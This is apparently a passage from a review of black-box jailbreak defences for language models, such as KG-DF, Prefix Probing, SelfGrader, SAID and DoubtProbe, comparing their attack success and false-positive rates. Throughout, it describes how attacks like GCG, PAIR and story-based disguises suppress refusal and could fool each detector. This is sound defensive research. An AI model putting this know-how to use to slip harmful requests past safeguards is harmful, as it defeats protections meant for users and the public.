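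That makes Liu and colleagues' result puzzling, because Self-Reminder cut GCG's success rate from 88% to 0% on Vicuna-7B. The kind of attack probably explains most of the difference. Nearly all the prompts that Xie and colleagues used were role play, which still makes sense with a reminder around it. GCG suffixes are fragile, so an added sentence may break one. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found a similar effect with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. Jailbreak prompts that had worked on the models alone failed once the system added documents. Optimising the prompts with documents in place made them more effective again.

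In a more recent test, Yin and colleagues ran nine sets of fixed harmful prompts on Qwen2.5-72B and also found that plain instructions can block many attacks. Self-Reminder cut the average ASR from 24% to 11% and PAIR's from 45% to 24%, but it only cut the ASR of role-play prompts based on the "DAN" jailbreak from 43% to 40%. Goal Prioritization, an instruction to put safety before helpfulness, cut the average to 6% and PAIR's to 4%, though DAN prompts still succeeded 33% of the time. The instruction wrongly refused 2% of harmless prompts on AlpacaEval and 8% on OR-Bench. Its reduction on PAIR was of the same order as KG-DF's and needed no graph, although the two were tested on different models.

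Liu and colleagues ran two comparisons that help to separate the parts of KG-DF. In the first, they varied how the target model used the retrieved triples:

- Attaching the triples directly to the prompt gave an ASR of 13%.
- Turning the triples into a sentence first, then attaching that, gave 11%.
- Making the target model restate the warning and judge the request before answering gave 0%.

The judging step therefore did a lot of the work. In the second comparison, they varied the method of extracting keywords, and had GPT-4 rate how relevant the keywords were to the original prompt:

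| Keyword extractor | Relevance of keywords | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 85% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 83% | 2% |
| Named entity recognition | 67% | 6% |
| TF-IDF | 37% | 9% |

The last two methods are older and simpler. Named entity recognition picks out names of people, places and things, while TF-IDF picks words that are common in the prompt but rare elsewhere. TF-IDF's keywords often had little to do with the request, yet the ASR reached only 9%. If the defence depended mainly on retrieving the right fact, it should have failed much more often with these keywords.

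Relevance seems to matter somewhat. The published rates are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per test. With that many prompts, a rise from 0% to 9% is unlikely to be chance, though a rise to 2% or 3% could be. My guess is that the warning and the judging step stop most attacks, and that relevant facts help with the few that remain. I can't be more certain because Liu and colleagues don't give the undefended ASR for either comparison or say which attack and target model they used.

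Their own example also suggests that the facts needn't closely match the request. The request is about infiltrating a government agency, but the attached warning is about hacking a corporate network, so it conveys little more than that something related is a crime.

A better test would keep the judging step but replace the retrieved facts with a generic warning or random triples. If the ASR stayed near zero, the graph would be adding little protection. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023) uses a similar control. It compares adding retrieved triples to factual questions with adding random triples about the entities each question mentions.

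Research on RAG shows why the control matters. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) asked five open models harmful questions with no documents, with related documents and with random harmless ones. All five gave the fewest unsafe answers with random documents. But the share of questions they answered correctly fell from 6–26% with no documents to 0.3–3.2% with random ones, perhaps because they tried to answer from documents that didn't contain the answer. Related documents had mixed effects, and Qwen-2.5-7B was less safe with them than with no documents.

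Even harmless text can make a model less safe. When An and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B retrieved Wikipedia passages, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, although about 95% of the sets of passages contained nothing unsafe. In some cases the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on avoiding pursuit. Both studies used undisguised harmful questions, and neither included a warning or a judging step, so their figures don't predict how KG-DF would behave. They do show that added text can make a model more or less safe, regardless of the designer's intent.

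### Where KG-DF could fail

The keyword extractor reads text that the attacker wrote. In the example above, suppose the story misled the extractor into returning "short story, pharmacist", with the embedding (−1, 2, 2). Similarity to the fraud triple would drop from 0.89 to 0.44, and to the fiction triple it would rise from 0 to 0.89. The target model would then get a "warning" that short stories are fiction, which gives it no reason to refuse and might even support the disguise.

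Liu and colleagues chose a language model as the extractor partly because simpler methods miss altered spellings, such as a digit in place of a letter. But a language model can misread a prompt or follow instructions hidden in it. Defences that ask a model to state the intent behind a prompt can fail in the same ways.

The graph also covers only the harms its designers listed. Its 16 safety categories include animal abuse, political sensitivity and role play, but none is devoted to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Terrorism appears only as a branch of two broader categories. For a request about a missing harm, the defence would still retrieve the closest available triples, but these would provide little relevant information, though the target model might refuse anyway.

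Other defences that use explicit safety knowledge also depend on a list. *R²-Guard* (2024) describes a guard that estimates the probability that a prompt belongs to each of several harm categories, then combines these estimates using weighted logical rules. Its designers can add a category by editing the rules. *PL-Guard* (2026) has a model check each request against a list of descriptions, which covers weapons, chemical harm and biological harm, as well as protective or defensive requests.

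A knowledge graph should also be easy to extend, which Liu and colleagues give as a reason for using one. A new harm could be described without examples of every way to disguise it, which a store of past attacks would need. However, they didn't test adding to the graph and leave incremental updates to future work. They also don't report checking the sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote, so errors in them could end up in the warnings.

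None of these tests used an attack designed against KG-DF. GCG, TAP and PAIR all predate it, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether TAP and PAIR could revise their prompts after seeing the defended model's replies. The near-zero ASRs therefore show that KG-DF stops several existing attacks on older models, but not how it would fare against an attacker who knew about the extractor and the judging step.

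### A graph of the prompt itself

Fang and Fang (2026), in *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts*, also use a graph, but they build it from the prompt and look up no outside facts. Their defence, Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement (APD), assumes that an adversarial prompt has a harmful part and a harmless part that a program can separate. It works in five steps:

1. An encoder such as BERT, a small language model, converts each token into an embedding.
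2. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, reduces the embeddings to a shorter list of numbers. Its training is meant to represent the harmful and harmless parts separately.
3. APD builds a graph in which each token is a point, and the cosine similarity between two tokens is the strength of the link between them. It then measures how easily the graph splits into two groups.
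4. A small classifier, trained on labelled prompts, uses the results of steps 2 and 3 to decide whether the prompt is adversarial.
5. If it is, APD removes or rephrases the harmful part and sends the rest to the target model.

The goal of step 2 is to minimise the mutual information between the two parts, I(a; b) = H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b), where H is entropy. Mutual information is zero when one part gives no information about the other.

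Step 3 uses the graph's Laplacian matrix, L = D − A. A contains the strength of every link, and D contains the total strength of each token's links. The second-smallest eigenvalue of L, written λ₂, is low when the graph has two groups with only weak links between them. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, two about a story and two about forgery. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs, λ₂ is 0.4, and it rises to 3.6 if the similarity between the pairs is 0.9. The eigenvector for λ₂ shows which tokens belong to which group.

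A low λ₂ can indicate that a prompt contains two loosely related topics, but not that either is harmful. A request for a recipe and a train timetable might have an equally low λ₂. The classifier has to learn from its training examples which prompts are harmful, which makes APD closer to a guard model than to KG-DF. APD counts as a black-box defence because it needs the text of the prompt, a separate encoder and labelled attacks, but not the target model's weights or activations.

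Fang and Fang report that APD had an average detection accuracy of 92.3% on three datasets, with a false positive rate of 3.7%, and reduced harmful outputs by 87.4%. A classifier that checked the target model's outputs had an accuracy of 84.1% and a false positive rate of 5.0%. APD took 12.3 milliseconds per prompt. Its accuracy was 89.7% on 1,000 new adversarial prompts, made with paraphrasing and disguises absent from the training data.

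They also tested APD without its graph features, a kind of comparison that KG-DF lacks. Accuracy fell to 85.3%, and the reduction in harmful outputs shrank to 78.6%. Removing the autoencoder lowered accuracy slightly more, to 82.7%. So the graph seems to help APD, though most of its accuracy comes from other parts.

It is hard to tell how well these results would carry over to a real product. Fang and Fang don't name the target model, even though the number of harmful outputs depends on it. They didn't compare APD with guard models such as Llama Guard or WildGuard. Their largest dataset comes from research on toxic language, which is a different problem from jailbreaks. They also didn't test any attacks that adapt to APD.

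Fang and Fang also offer a mathematical bound on the classifier's errors. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new prompts ≤ error on training prompts + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where m is the number of training prompts, here 14,700, and |H| is the number of different classifiers that the training could produce. A standard network of this size has about three million weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the square root would be more than 8. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing in practice. It also assumes that new prompts resemble the training prompts, and an attacker has every reason to write ones that don't.

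## Can the probability of a refusal reveal a harmful request?

A safety-trained model is usually more likely to refuse a harmful request than a harmless one, even when it answers both. Prefix Probing, which Yang and colleagues compared with guard models, uses this difference to detect harmful requests. At its best it matched the strongest of those guards on average, and it added only a few milliseconds per prompt. It did worse on a test set with many disguised requests, probably because a jailbreak works by making refusal less likely, which weakens the difference the detector relies on.

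Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) had already used the same difference in *Toxicity Detection for Free*. They had Llama 2 write 100 answers to each of 200 prompts, and it refused toxic prompts far more often than harmless ones. Generating 100 answers per prompt is impractical for a public service, so they trained a small classifier on the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its answer. At a false positive rate of 0.1% on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, the classifier caught 42.5% of toxic prompts, while the first Llama Guard caught 5.3%. The signal depended on the model's own safety training, and the detector worked better for models that resisted more jailbreaks. Storing Llama 2's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, cut the share of toxic prompts caught by more than half.

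### How Prefix Probing works

Prefix Probing needs no trained classifier. It uses five typical openings of an agreeing answer and five of a refusal, and checks how probable each one is after the user's prompt. The target model doesn't have to write any of them. For a prompt x and an opening with tokens t₁ … t_L, the average log-probability per token is

ℓ = (1/L) × Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Dividing by L keeps a long opening from scoring lower simply because it has more tokens. The harmfulness score is then

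s(x) = ℓ_ref(x) − ℓ_agr(x)

where ℓ_ref is the mean of ℓ over the refusal openings and ℓ_agr is the mean over the agreement openings. The detector flags the prompt if s(x) is above a threshold τ.

Suppose there is only one opening of each kind, "I can't" and "Here is", with two tokens each. The probabilities below are invented:

| Request | p("I") | p("can't") after "I" | ℓ_ref | p("Here") | p("is") after "Here" | ℓ_agr | Score |
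|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to renew a passport | 0.02 | 0.05 | −3.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.80 | −2.65 |
| How to forge a passport | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −2.30 | 2.01 |

With a threshold of 0, the detector lets the first request through and flags the second.

Models differ in how they phrase refusals, so Yang and colleagues search for the best openings for each model in advance. They use a beam search, which keeps a few of the best candidates at each step instead of trying every possible string:

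1. It starts with an empty opening, 30 harmful prompts and 30 harmless ones.
2. It adds each of the likeliest next tokens to the opening, which gives several longer candidates.
3. For each candidate, it computes ℓ averaged over the harmless prompts, minus ℓ averaged over the harmful ones.
4. It keeps the candidates for which this difference is furthest from zero, including some positive and some negative ones.
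5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the openings reach a maximum length.

After redundant openings are removed by hand, those with a positive difference form the agreement set and those with a negative difference form the refusal set. Many are predictable, such as "I'd be happy to" and "I can't assist" for Llama 3.1 70B, but others are strange. The refusal openings for Qwen2.5-7B include a mixture of English and Chinese, and the agreement openings for Qwen3-32B include "denison" and "denotes". An opening only has to separate the two kinds of prompt, even if the model would never begin an answer with it.

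The method is fast because the target model has to process the prompt anyway. The server stores the intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. To score an opening, the server reuses this cache and processes only the opening's few tokens, so the added time hardly depends on the prompt's length. Reusing the cache cut the added time from 24–246 milliseconds to 3–15 milliseconds.

### What the tests found

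Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight open models, with the same five sets of labelled prompts that they used for guard models. They also asked each model directly, in a separate prompt, whether the request was safe. F1 scores are out of 100 and, like the AUCs, cover all five sets:

| Target model | AUC, hand-written openings | AUC, searched openings | F1, searched openings | F1, asking directly | Added time (ms) |
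|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.685 | 0.871 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.759 | 0.886 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 15.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.813 | 0.907 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.836 | 0.872 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.873 | 0.874 | 83.5 | 85.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.912 | 0.915 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.299 | 0.840 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.654 | 0.827 | 78.6 | 85.9 | 11.8 |

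On six of the models, the openings did about as well as asking directly, which takes much longer because the model has to write out a verdict. On the two Qwen3 models, the openings scored six or seven points lower.

The search made little difference on the larger Qwen2.5 models but a large difference on Qwen3-8B. An AUC of 0.299 is worse than guessing, since harmful prompts usually scored lower than harmless ones. Qwen3 models can reason before they answer, so their output may be unlikely to start with a stock refusal, whatever the prompt. That would explain why ordinary openings failed and the search settled on odd ones. Openings also transferred poorly between reasoning models and conversational ones. Within a family, they transferred well from smaller models to larger ones but less well the other way. An operator who changes models will therefore probably need to run the search again.

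Prefix Probing with Qwen2.5-72B had an average F1 of 86.1, slightly above the 85.6 of both WildGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard. But Qwen2.5-72B was the best of eight models, which averaged 82.9 overall. The small lead also depends on OpenAI's moderation set, where Prefix Probing scored 79.3 with Qwen2.5-72B and strict mode put Qwen3Guard at a disadvantage.

Yang and colleagues don't say how they chose the threshold, which affects F1 but not AUC. They also don't report how many harmful prompts the method catches at a very low false positive rate, the figure that Hu, Piet and colleagues consider most relevant in practice.

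### What a jailbreak does to the score

GCG makes an agreeing opening more likely, which raises ℓ_agr, half of the Prefix Probing score. It therefore works against that defence even if the attacker has never heard of it. A perplexity filter forces the attacker to balance effectiveness against natural wording, but a refusal score creates no such conflict, because a prompt that makes the model more likely to answer also tends to look safer.

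The score can still reveal a harmful request if the jailbreak lowers it only part of the way. Suppose, in the same invented example, that someone hides the request for a forged passport in a story. The refusal probabilities become 0.10 and 0.30, the agreement probabilities become 0.30 and 0.50, and the score drops from 2.01 to −0.80. Agreement is now more likely than refusal, but the score is still well above the −2.65 of the honest request, so a threshold of −1.5 would catch it. Lowering the threshold would also flag more harmless prompts, and a better disguise could bring the score down to −2.65 or below.

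Studies of models' activations suggest that some jailbreaks disguise a harmful request well enough to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) examined a pattern of activation that controls refusal in Qwen 1.8B Chat. The pattern was strong for 128 harmful instructions and stayed strong when the researchers added random suffixes, but an adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level seen with harmless instructions. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect across five models and seven kinds of jailbreak. The attacks strengthened the components that promote agreement and suppressed those that promote refusal.

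Signs that a request is harmful may remain inside the model even when a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A detector that read the harmfulness signal from Qwen2's activations recognised 75% of successful persuasion-based jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3 recognised 18%. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that earlier traces of refusal often persist inside the model after GCG has suppressed the final signal.

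Reading these traces requires white-box access. A black-box defender can only ask the model whether a request is harmful and hope that the answer draws on the harmfulness signal. He and colleagues found that jailbreaks also shift the model's representation of a harmful request towards that of a safe one, so asking may not always work. The two findings are compatible if some kinds of jailbreak stop the model from recognising the harm and others only stop it from refusing.

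The first words of an answer also don't always show whether the model refuses. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026), the first token was misleading in about 10% of samples, most of them from a few jailbreak methods.

The results on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts, are consistent with this. Prefix Probing scored between 80.8 and 82.1 with its three best models, compared with 89.7 for the largest Qwen3Guard. On the other four sets, Prefix Probing with Qwen2.5-72B averaged 87.3 and Qwen3Guard averaged 84.6, so the deficit comes entirely from WildGuardTest, the set with the most disguised requests. Prefix Probing still beat Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 on that set, which suggests that the probability of a refusal is a usable signal for many of its prompts.

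WildGuardTest is a fairly gentle test of this weakness because its prompts are static and many of them may not succeed against the models that Yang and colleagues probed. Yang and colleagues don't report separate results for prompts that have already made the target model comply, which are the hardest cases for the method. They also didn't test an attacker who tries to lower the score.

### How black-box is it?

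Yang and colleagues describe Prefix Probing as a black-box method because it doesn't need weights or activations. But it does need log-probabilities for strings that the defender chooses, including ones the model would almost never write, and many commercial APIs don't provide these. An API that lists only the few most likely next tokens may leave out "I can't" when the model is about to agree. The method's speed also depends on reusing the cache, which only the server's operator can arrange.

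The method therefore suits a firm that hosts an open model on its own servers better than one that rents access to a closed model. A firm with its own servers could also use white-box defences, though these aren't necessarily better. Yang and colleagues tested one called HSF, which trains a classifier on the model's activations. Its average F1 was between 73 and 76, lower than Prefix Probing's on every model.

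A firm with a closed target model could run the probe on a second, open model. Hu, Piet and colleagues suggest this for their own detector when the target model has lost its safety training. The firm would have to run an extra model, but an attacker would then have to fool both. SAID, a defence that attaches a short string to the request and checks for a refusal, doesn't need probabilities.

### Confidence in the first token

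Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD) needs much less information, only the probability of the most likely first token. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) observed in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* that this probability is often lower for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts. They suggest that both causes Wei and colleagues proposed for jailbreaks lower the model's confidence in its first token. FJD flags a prompt if the probability is below a threshold.

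The difference is often small, so FJD makes two adjustments. It puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt, which tends to raise the model's confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. It also divides the model's raw scores for each token, called logits, by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities:

P = max over tokens i of exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

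where z is the logit and T the temperature. This can change which of two prompts looks more confident. Chen and colleagues give an example with three tokens. Logits of (10, 9, 1) give a top probability of 0.73, and logits of (10, 8, 8) give 0.79. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. The second prompt has more strong alternatives to its first choice, and a higher temperature gives them more weight.

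Chen and colleagues tested FJD on six open models with four groups of attacks. Its AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 and was usually higher than those of the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM. Processing the test prompts took 396 seconds with FJD and 394 seconds without it. FJD also worked on ChatGPT-3.5, whose API returned token probabilities, with an AUC of about 0.95 on attacks developed against other models.

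Without the added instruction, the signal could point the wrong way. On AutoDAN's fluent prompts, the AUC was 0.17 for Vicuna-7B and 0.05 for Vicuna-13B. These jailbreaks made the models more confident than harmless prompts did, presumably because they made agreement nearly certain. Surprisingly, adding the instruction, a single bland sentence, raised the AUCs to 0.80 and 0.94, but an operator couldn't safely assume that it would correct the signal for every new model or attack.

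FJD also isn't suited to plain harmful requests, because a model can be very confident when it refuses. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B gave "I", the usual start of its refusals, an average probability of 0.95 after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token averaged only 0.26, so FJD would tend to pass the harmful ones. This does little damage if the model then refuses them, but it probably explains much of FJD's low average F1 of 66 to 77 in the tests by Yang and colleagues, which included many plain requests. Yang and colleagues also left the temperature at 1, whereas Chen and colleagues had tuned it.

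Chen and colleagues tested FJD against an attacker who knew about it, by modifying GCG to search for suffixes with the detector in place. When the attacker had full access to Vicuna-7B, FJD's AUC fell to 0.48, about the same as guessing. When the attacker instead developed the suffixes on Llama 2 or Guanaco and then tried them on Vicuna, the AUC was about 0.9. Chen and colleagues conclude that FJD resists transferred attacks, and suggest keeping the detector secret. But the AUC doesn't show how many of the transferred suffixes still jailbroke Vicuna. If most of them failed, detecting them would be of little value.

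### Asking for a grade

SelfGrader asks about harm instead of measuring how ready the model is to answer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, put the user's prompt inside a longer one that asks a model to grade it. The grader is normally the target model itself, but it can be a separate model, so a firm could use SelfGrader with a closed target. The method works as follows:

1. One prompt asks how malicious the request is, from 0 to 100, and includes example requests with their grades.
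2. A second prompt asks how harmless the request is, on the same scale.
3. For each prompt, SelfGrader reads the probabilities of the number tokens from 0 to 100, keeps the 20 highest and rescales them to add up to 1.
4. It uses them to compute an average grade, s⁺ for malice and s⁻ for harmlessness.
5. It computes ½ s⁺ + ½ (100 − s⁻) and blocks the request if the result is above 50.

Suppose the model gives a malice grade of 90 a probability of 0.6 and a grade of 65 a probability of 0.4. Then s⁺ = 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 65 = 80. If s⁻ is 30, the final score is 75, and SelfGrader blocks the request. The average reflects the model's uncertainty, which a single written grade would lose.

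Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader on six sets of attacks, including hand-written jailbreaks, GCG, harmful requests in Bengali and the multi-turn ActorAttack. The first three columns of figures below are averages over these sets. The false positive rates count only requests that SelfGrader blocked. All figures are percentages.

| Target model | ASR, no defence | ASR, SelfGrader | Attacks let through | FPR, AlpacaEval | FPR, OR-Bench |
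|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 54.9 | 7.4 | 18.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

These results are better than those of any practical guard in the same comparison. On Llama-3-8B, WildGuard let through 39% of attacks when it screened prompts, and Llama Guard let through 70%. SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds per prompt, much slower than Prefix Probing, though the two teams used different hardware.

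SelfGrader did worst with Vicuna-13B. It let through 55% of the hand-written jailbreaks, and 25% of them ended in a harmful answer. Vicuna's weak safety training is a likelier explanation than its coarser grades. The grades were coarser because Vicuna's tokenizer has single tokens only for the digits 0 to 9, but this can't be the main reason, since a ten-point scale on Llama-3-8B let through only 6% of attacks. If weak safety training is the cause, SelfGrader has the same dependence on the model that Hu, Piet and colleagues found. A firm whose target model has poor safeguards should probably use a different model as the grader.

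The perfect results on two Qwen models are harder to explain. SelfGrader separated about 2,200 attacks from 2,100 harmless prompts without error, even on OR-Bench. The results on Llama-3-8B also depend heavily on the settings. Cutting the weight of the malice grade from 50% to 40% raised the share of hand-written jailbreaks let through from 1.3% to 36.9%. Keeping 10 or 40 number tokens instead of 20 raised it to about 8%. Zhang and colleagues compared these settings on the same hand-written jailbreaks and OR-Bench prompts from their main results, so the defaults may suit those prompts unusually well.

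SelfGrader needed both grades. It blocked 77% of harmless programming tasks when it used only the malice grade, and let through between 43% and 100% of each set of attacks when it used only the harmlessness grade. It also needed the example grades, without which it let through 70% of attacks on average.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three attacks that revise their prompts in response to feedback. On Llama-3-8B, SelfGrader cut TAP's success rate from 14% to 6%, LLM-Fuzzer's from 49% to 2%, and that of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, from 91% to 0%. These results are stronger evidence than the static tests, particularly for X-Teaming, which still succeeded 77% of the time against Llama Guard. But TAP got 20% of its prompts past SelfGrader, and WildGuard did better against TAP, limiting its success rate to 2%.

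A fourth attack used some knowledge of the defence. It searched for a suffix that would make the grader more likely to output "0", the safest malice grade, and added it to hand-written jailbreaks. None of these got past SelfGrader. But equivalent suffixes aimed at Llama Guard and another defence, SelfDefend, barely changed their results either, so the attack seems to have been too weak to show much about any of the three. It also targeted a single token, while SelfGrader's decision depends on two averages over many tokens. Zhang and colleagues warn that future attacks may try to manipulate the grading prompt or the probabilities of the number tokens.

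## Does asking for the intent behind a prompt defeat disguise?

Asking a model to restate a prompt in plain words exposes many disguised requests, but it fails when the disguise also misleads the model doing the restating. The approach relies on the fact that every attacker must disguise a request enough to avoid a refusal, yet leave it clear enough for the target model to give a useful answer. A model that can give that answer should also be able to restate the request plainly, and safety-trained models refuse most plainly worded harmful requests.

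### How SAID works

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAID*, describe a defence that needs only the target model's text. SAID (Safety-Aware Intent Defense) has the target model summarise the prompt, then tests whether the model would refuse the summary:

1. It asks the target model to state the user's core goal in one sentence, ignoring background stories, examples and formatting tricks. If the prompt is longer than 500 tokens, SAID splits it into segments and gets a summary of each.
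2. It puts a short fixed string, the safety prefix, before each summary and sends the result to the target model, which can write up to 100 tokens in reply.
3. It searches each reply for typical refusal phrases.
4. If it finds a refusal in any reply, it refuses the original prompt. Otherwise it sends the original prompt to the target model as usual.

For the earlier story in which a pharmacist explains how to fake a sick note, the summary should be something like "how to fake a sick note", and the model then receives that request without the story. KG-DF, by contrast, leaves the whole story in the model's input. Splitting long prompts helps when an attacker scatters the goal through a long narrative. The instruction in step 1 doesn't mention safety, because a hint that the prompt may be harmful could make the model refuse harmless prompts.

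Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose the prefix for each target model by experiment. Another language model wrote 50 candidates in several styles. The researchers tried each one on a validation set of harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless everyday requests, then picked

π* = the prefix π with the highest A_safe(π), subject to A_benign(π) ≥ τ

where A_safe is the share of harmful requests that the model refused, A_benign is the share of harmless requests that it answered usefully, and τ is the lowest acceptable value of A_benign. On the open model Guanaco, the words "Can I" did well on both measures. "Could you explain" led to far fewer refusals of harmful requests, and "I'm a bit sad today" made the model handle harmless ones worse. Since such small changes of wording matter, an operator who switches models would probably need to choose a new prefix.

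### What the tests of SAID found

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested SAID on four open models with six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, two sets of disguised prompts (DeepInception and SAP30), and an attack that exploits the chat format. They also tested Intention Analysis (IA), an earlier defence in which the model states the user's intent and then answers the original prompt. A GPT-based judge scored harm from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Answer quality on 800 ordinary prompts is also out of 5. The last two columns give the time per token relative to the undefended model.

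| Target model | Harm, no defence | Harm, IA | Harm, SAID | Quality, no defence | Quality, IA | Quality, SAID | Time, IA | Time, SAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.34 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 3.84 | 3.33 | 3.76 | 2.21 | 1.32 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.01 | 3.61 | 3.97 | 1.96 | 1.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.55 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.06 | 2.41 | 4.00 | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Guanaco-13B | 4.16 | 2.26 | 1.27 | 3.66 | 3.28 | 3.39 | 2.40 | 1.24 |

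SAID and IA were about equally safe on three of the models, but SAID was much safer on Guanaco. SAID also did less damage to ordinary answers. The harm scores give only a rough idea of attack success rates. An average of 1.05 would mean one failure in 80 attempts if every failure scored 5, and more failures if some scored lower. SAID's worst result was an average of 1.94 on Guanaco against DeepInception, which hides the goal in stories within stories. Summarising the whole prompt at once did little against this attack, but splitting the prompt into segments and adding the prefix each helped.

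Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for SAID as a whole, but the quality scores allow an estimate. SAID never alters the answers it releases, so almost all the lost quality must come from refusing harmless requests. If each refusal scored 1 for quality, SAID refused about 1% of the ordinary prompts on Vicuna-13B, 2% on Llama-2-7B, 3% on Vicuna-7B and 10% on Guanaco. The true rates may be higher, since a polite refusal can earn points for clarity. The scores don't show how SAID treats harmless questions that sound alarming, such as those in XSTest.

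The time ratios understate the delay because they measure time per token, while the user also has to wait for at least two extra model calls before the answer begins, and more if the prompt is long. All the attacks were static, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues leave attacks aimed at the summary or the prefix to future work.

### Checking the intent in parallel

An older design avoids most of this delay. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) runs a second model to check the prompt while the target model is answering. The checker usually writes just "No" for a harmless prompt, so it tends to finish first. SelfDefend has a direct version, in which the checker looks for any harmful part of the prompt, and an intent version, in which it identifies the intention behind the prompt.

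SelfDefend cut the ASR to an average of 23.6% when GPT-3.5 was both target and checker, and to 5.0% when GPT-4 was both. The gap suggests that a checker needs to be fairly capable, although GPT-4 was also the stronger target. Wang, Wu and colleagues then trained a small checker based on Llama-2-7B to imitate GPT-4's verdicts on 38,961 prompts. It performed about as well as the GPT-4 version and added an average of at most 0.01 seconds to ordinary prompts.

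The two versions of SelfDefend differ only in the question they ask, so comparing them also shows how much asking about intent helps. When Yin and colleagues ran both on Qwen2.5-72B, the average ASR over nine sets of static prompts fell from 24% to 14% with the direct version and to 9% with the intent version. But about four-fifths of the difference between the versions comes from one set of prompts, produced by an automated random search. These succeeded 83% of the time with no defence, 47% with the direct version and 4% with the intent version. On the "DAN" role-play prompts, the rates were 43%, 39% and 37%. Asking about intent gave no advantage on the hardest code-like prompts, where the rates were 97%, 59% and 60%.

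### Rebuilding the request

DoubtProbe, from Yin and colleagues, doesn't assume that the restatement will be right. It checks whether the restatement has lost anything, and treats a loss as a sign of concealment. It has two branches, which run in parallel with each other and with the target model. The structural branch has three steps:

1. A model turns the prompt into a summary with fixed fields, such as the type of task, the user's goal, each block of text, code or data, and any steps for decoding or assembling content. Its instructions forbid it to judge whether the request is safe.
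2. A model rebuilds the request from the summary alone, without seeing the original prompt.
3. A model compares the rebuilt request with the original and blocks the prompt if important content, constraints or steps are missing or vaguer.

In the semantic branch, a model directly judges whether the original prompt seeks practical help with something harmful. DoubtProbe blocks the prompt if either branch flags it.

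Step 2 hides the original prompt so that the model can't restore what the summary left out. Yin and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let f(Q) be the summary of a prompt Q, and let φ(Q) be an important feature of it. If f(Q₁) = f(Q₂) but φ(Q₁) ≠ φ(Q₂), no method given only the summary can reliably restore the feature for both prompts. Suppose one program assembles a harmful instruction from a list of words, another sorts a shopping list, and both are summarised as "complete this code". The rebuilt requests will be equally vague, and step 3 should detect that the harmful program's details are missing.

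However, the shopping list has lost its details too, so the same rule could block an honest programmer. DoubtProbe's structural branch blocked one code-like attack because the rebuilt request described three blocks of code only in general terms, a reason unrelated to harm. DoubtProbe's FPR was only 1.9%, but that is the average for AlpacaEval and OR-Bench, which consist mostly of short requests in ordinary language. A firm that runs a coding assistant would need to test DoubtProbe on its own traffic.

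### What each branch catches

Yin and colleagues also ran each branch alone and a merged version in which the comparison step judges safety too. The average covers nine sets of static attack prompts, and all figures are percentages.

| Version | Average ASR | ASR, DAN role play | ASR, PAIR | ASR, code-like prompts | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.7 | 42.8 | 45.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Structural branch only | 10.8 | 42.3 | 34.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
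| Semantic branch only | 6.0 | 32.6 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Merged version | 4.8 | 32.1 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
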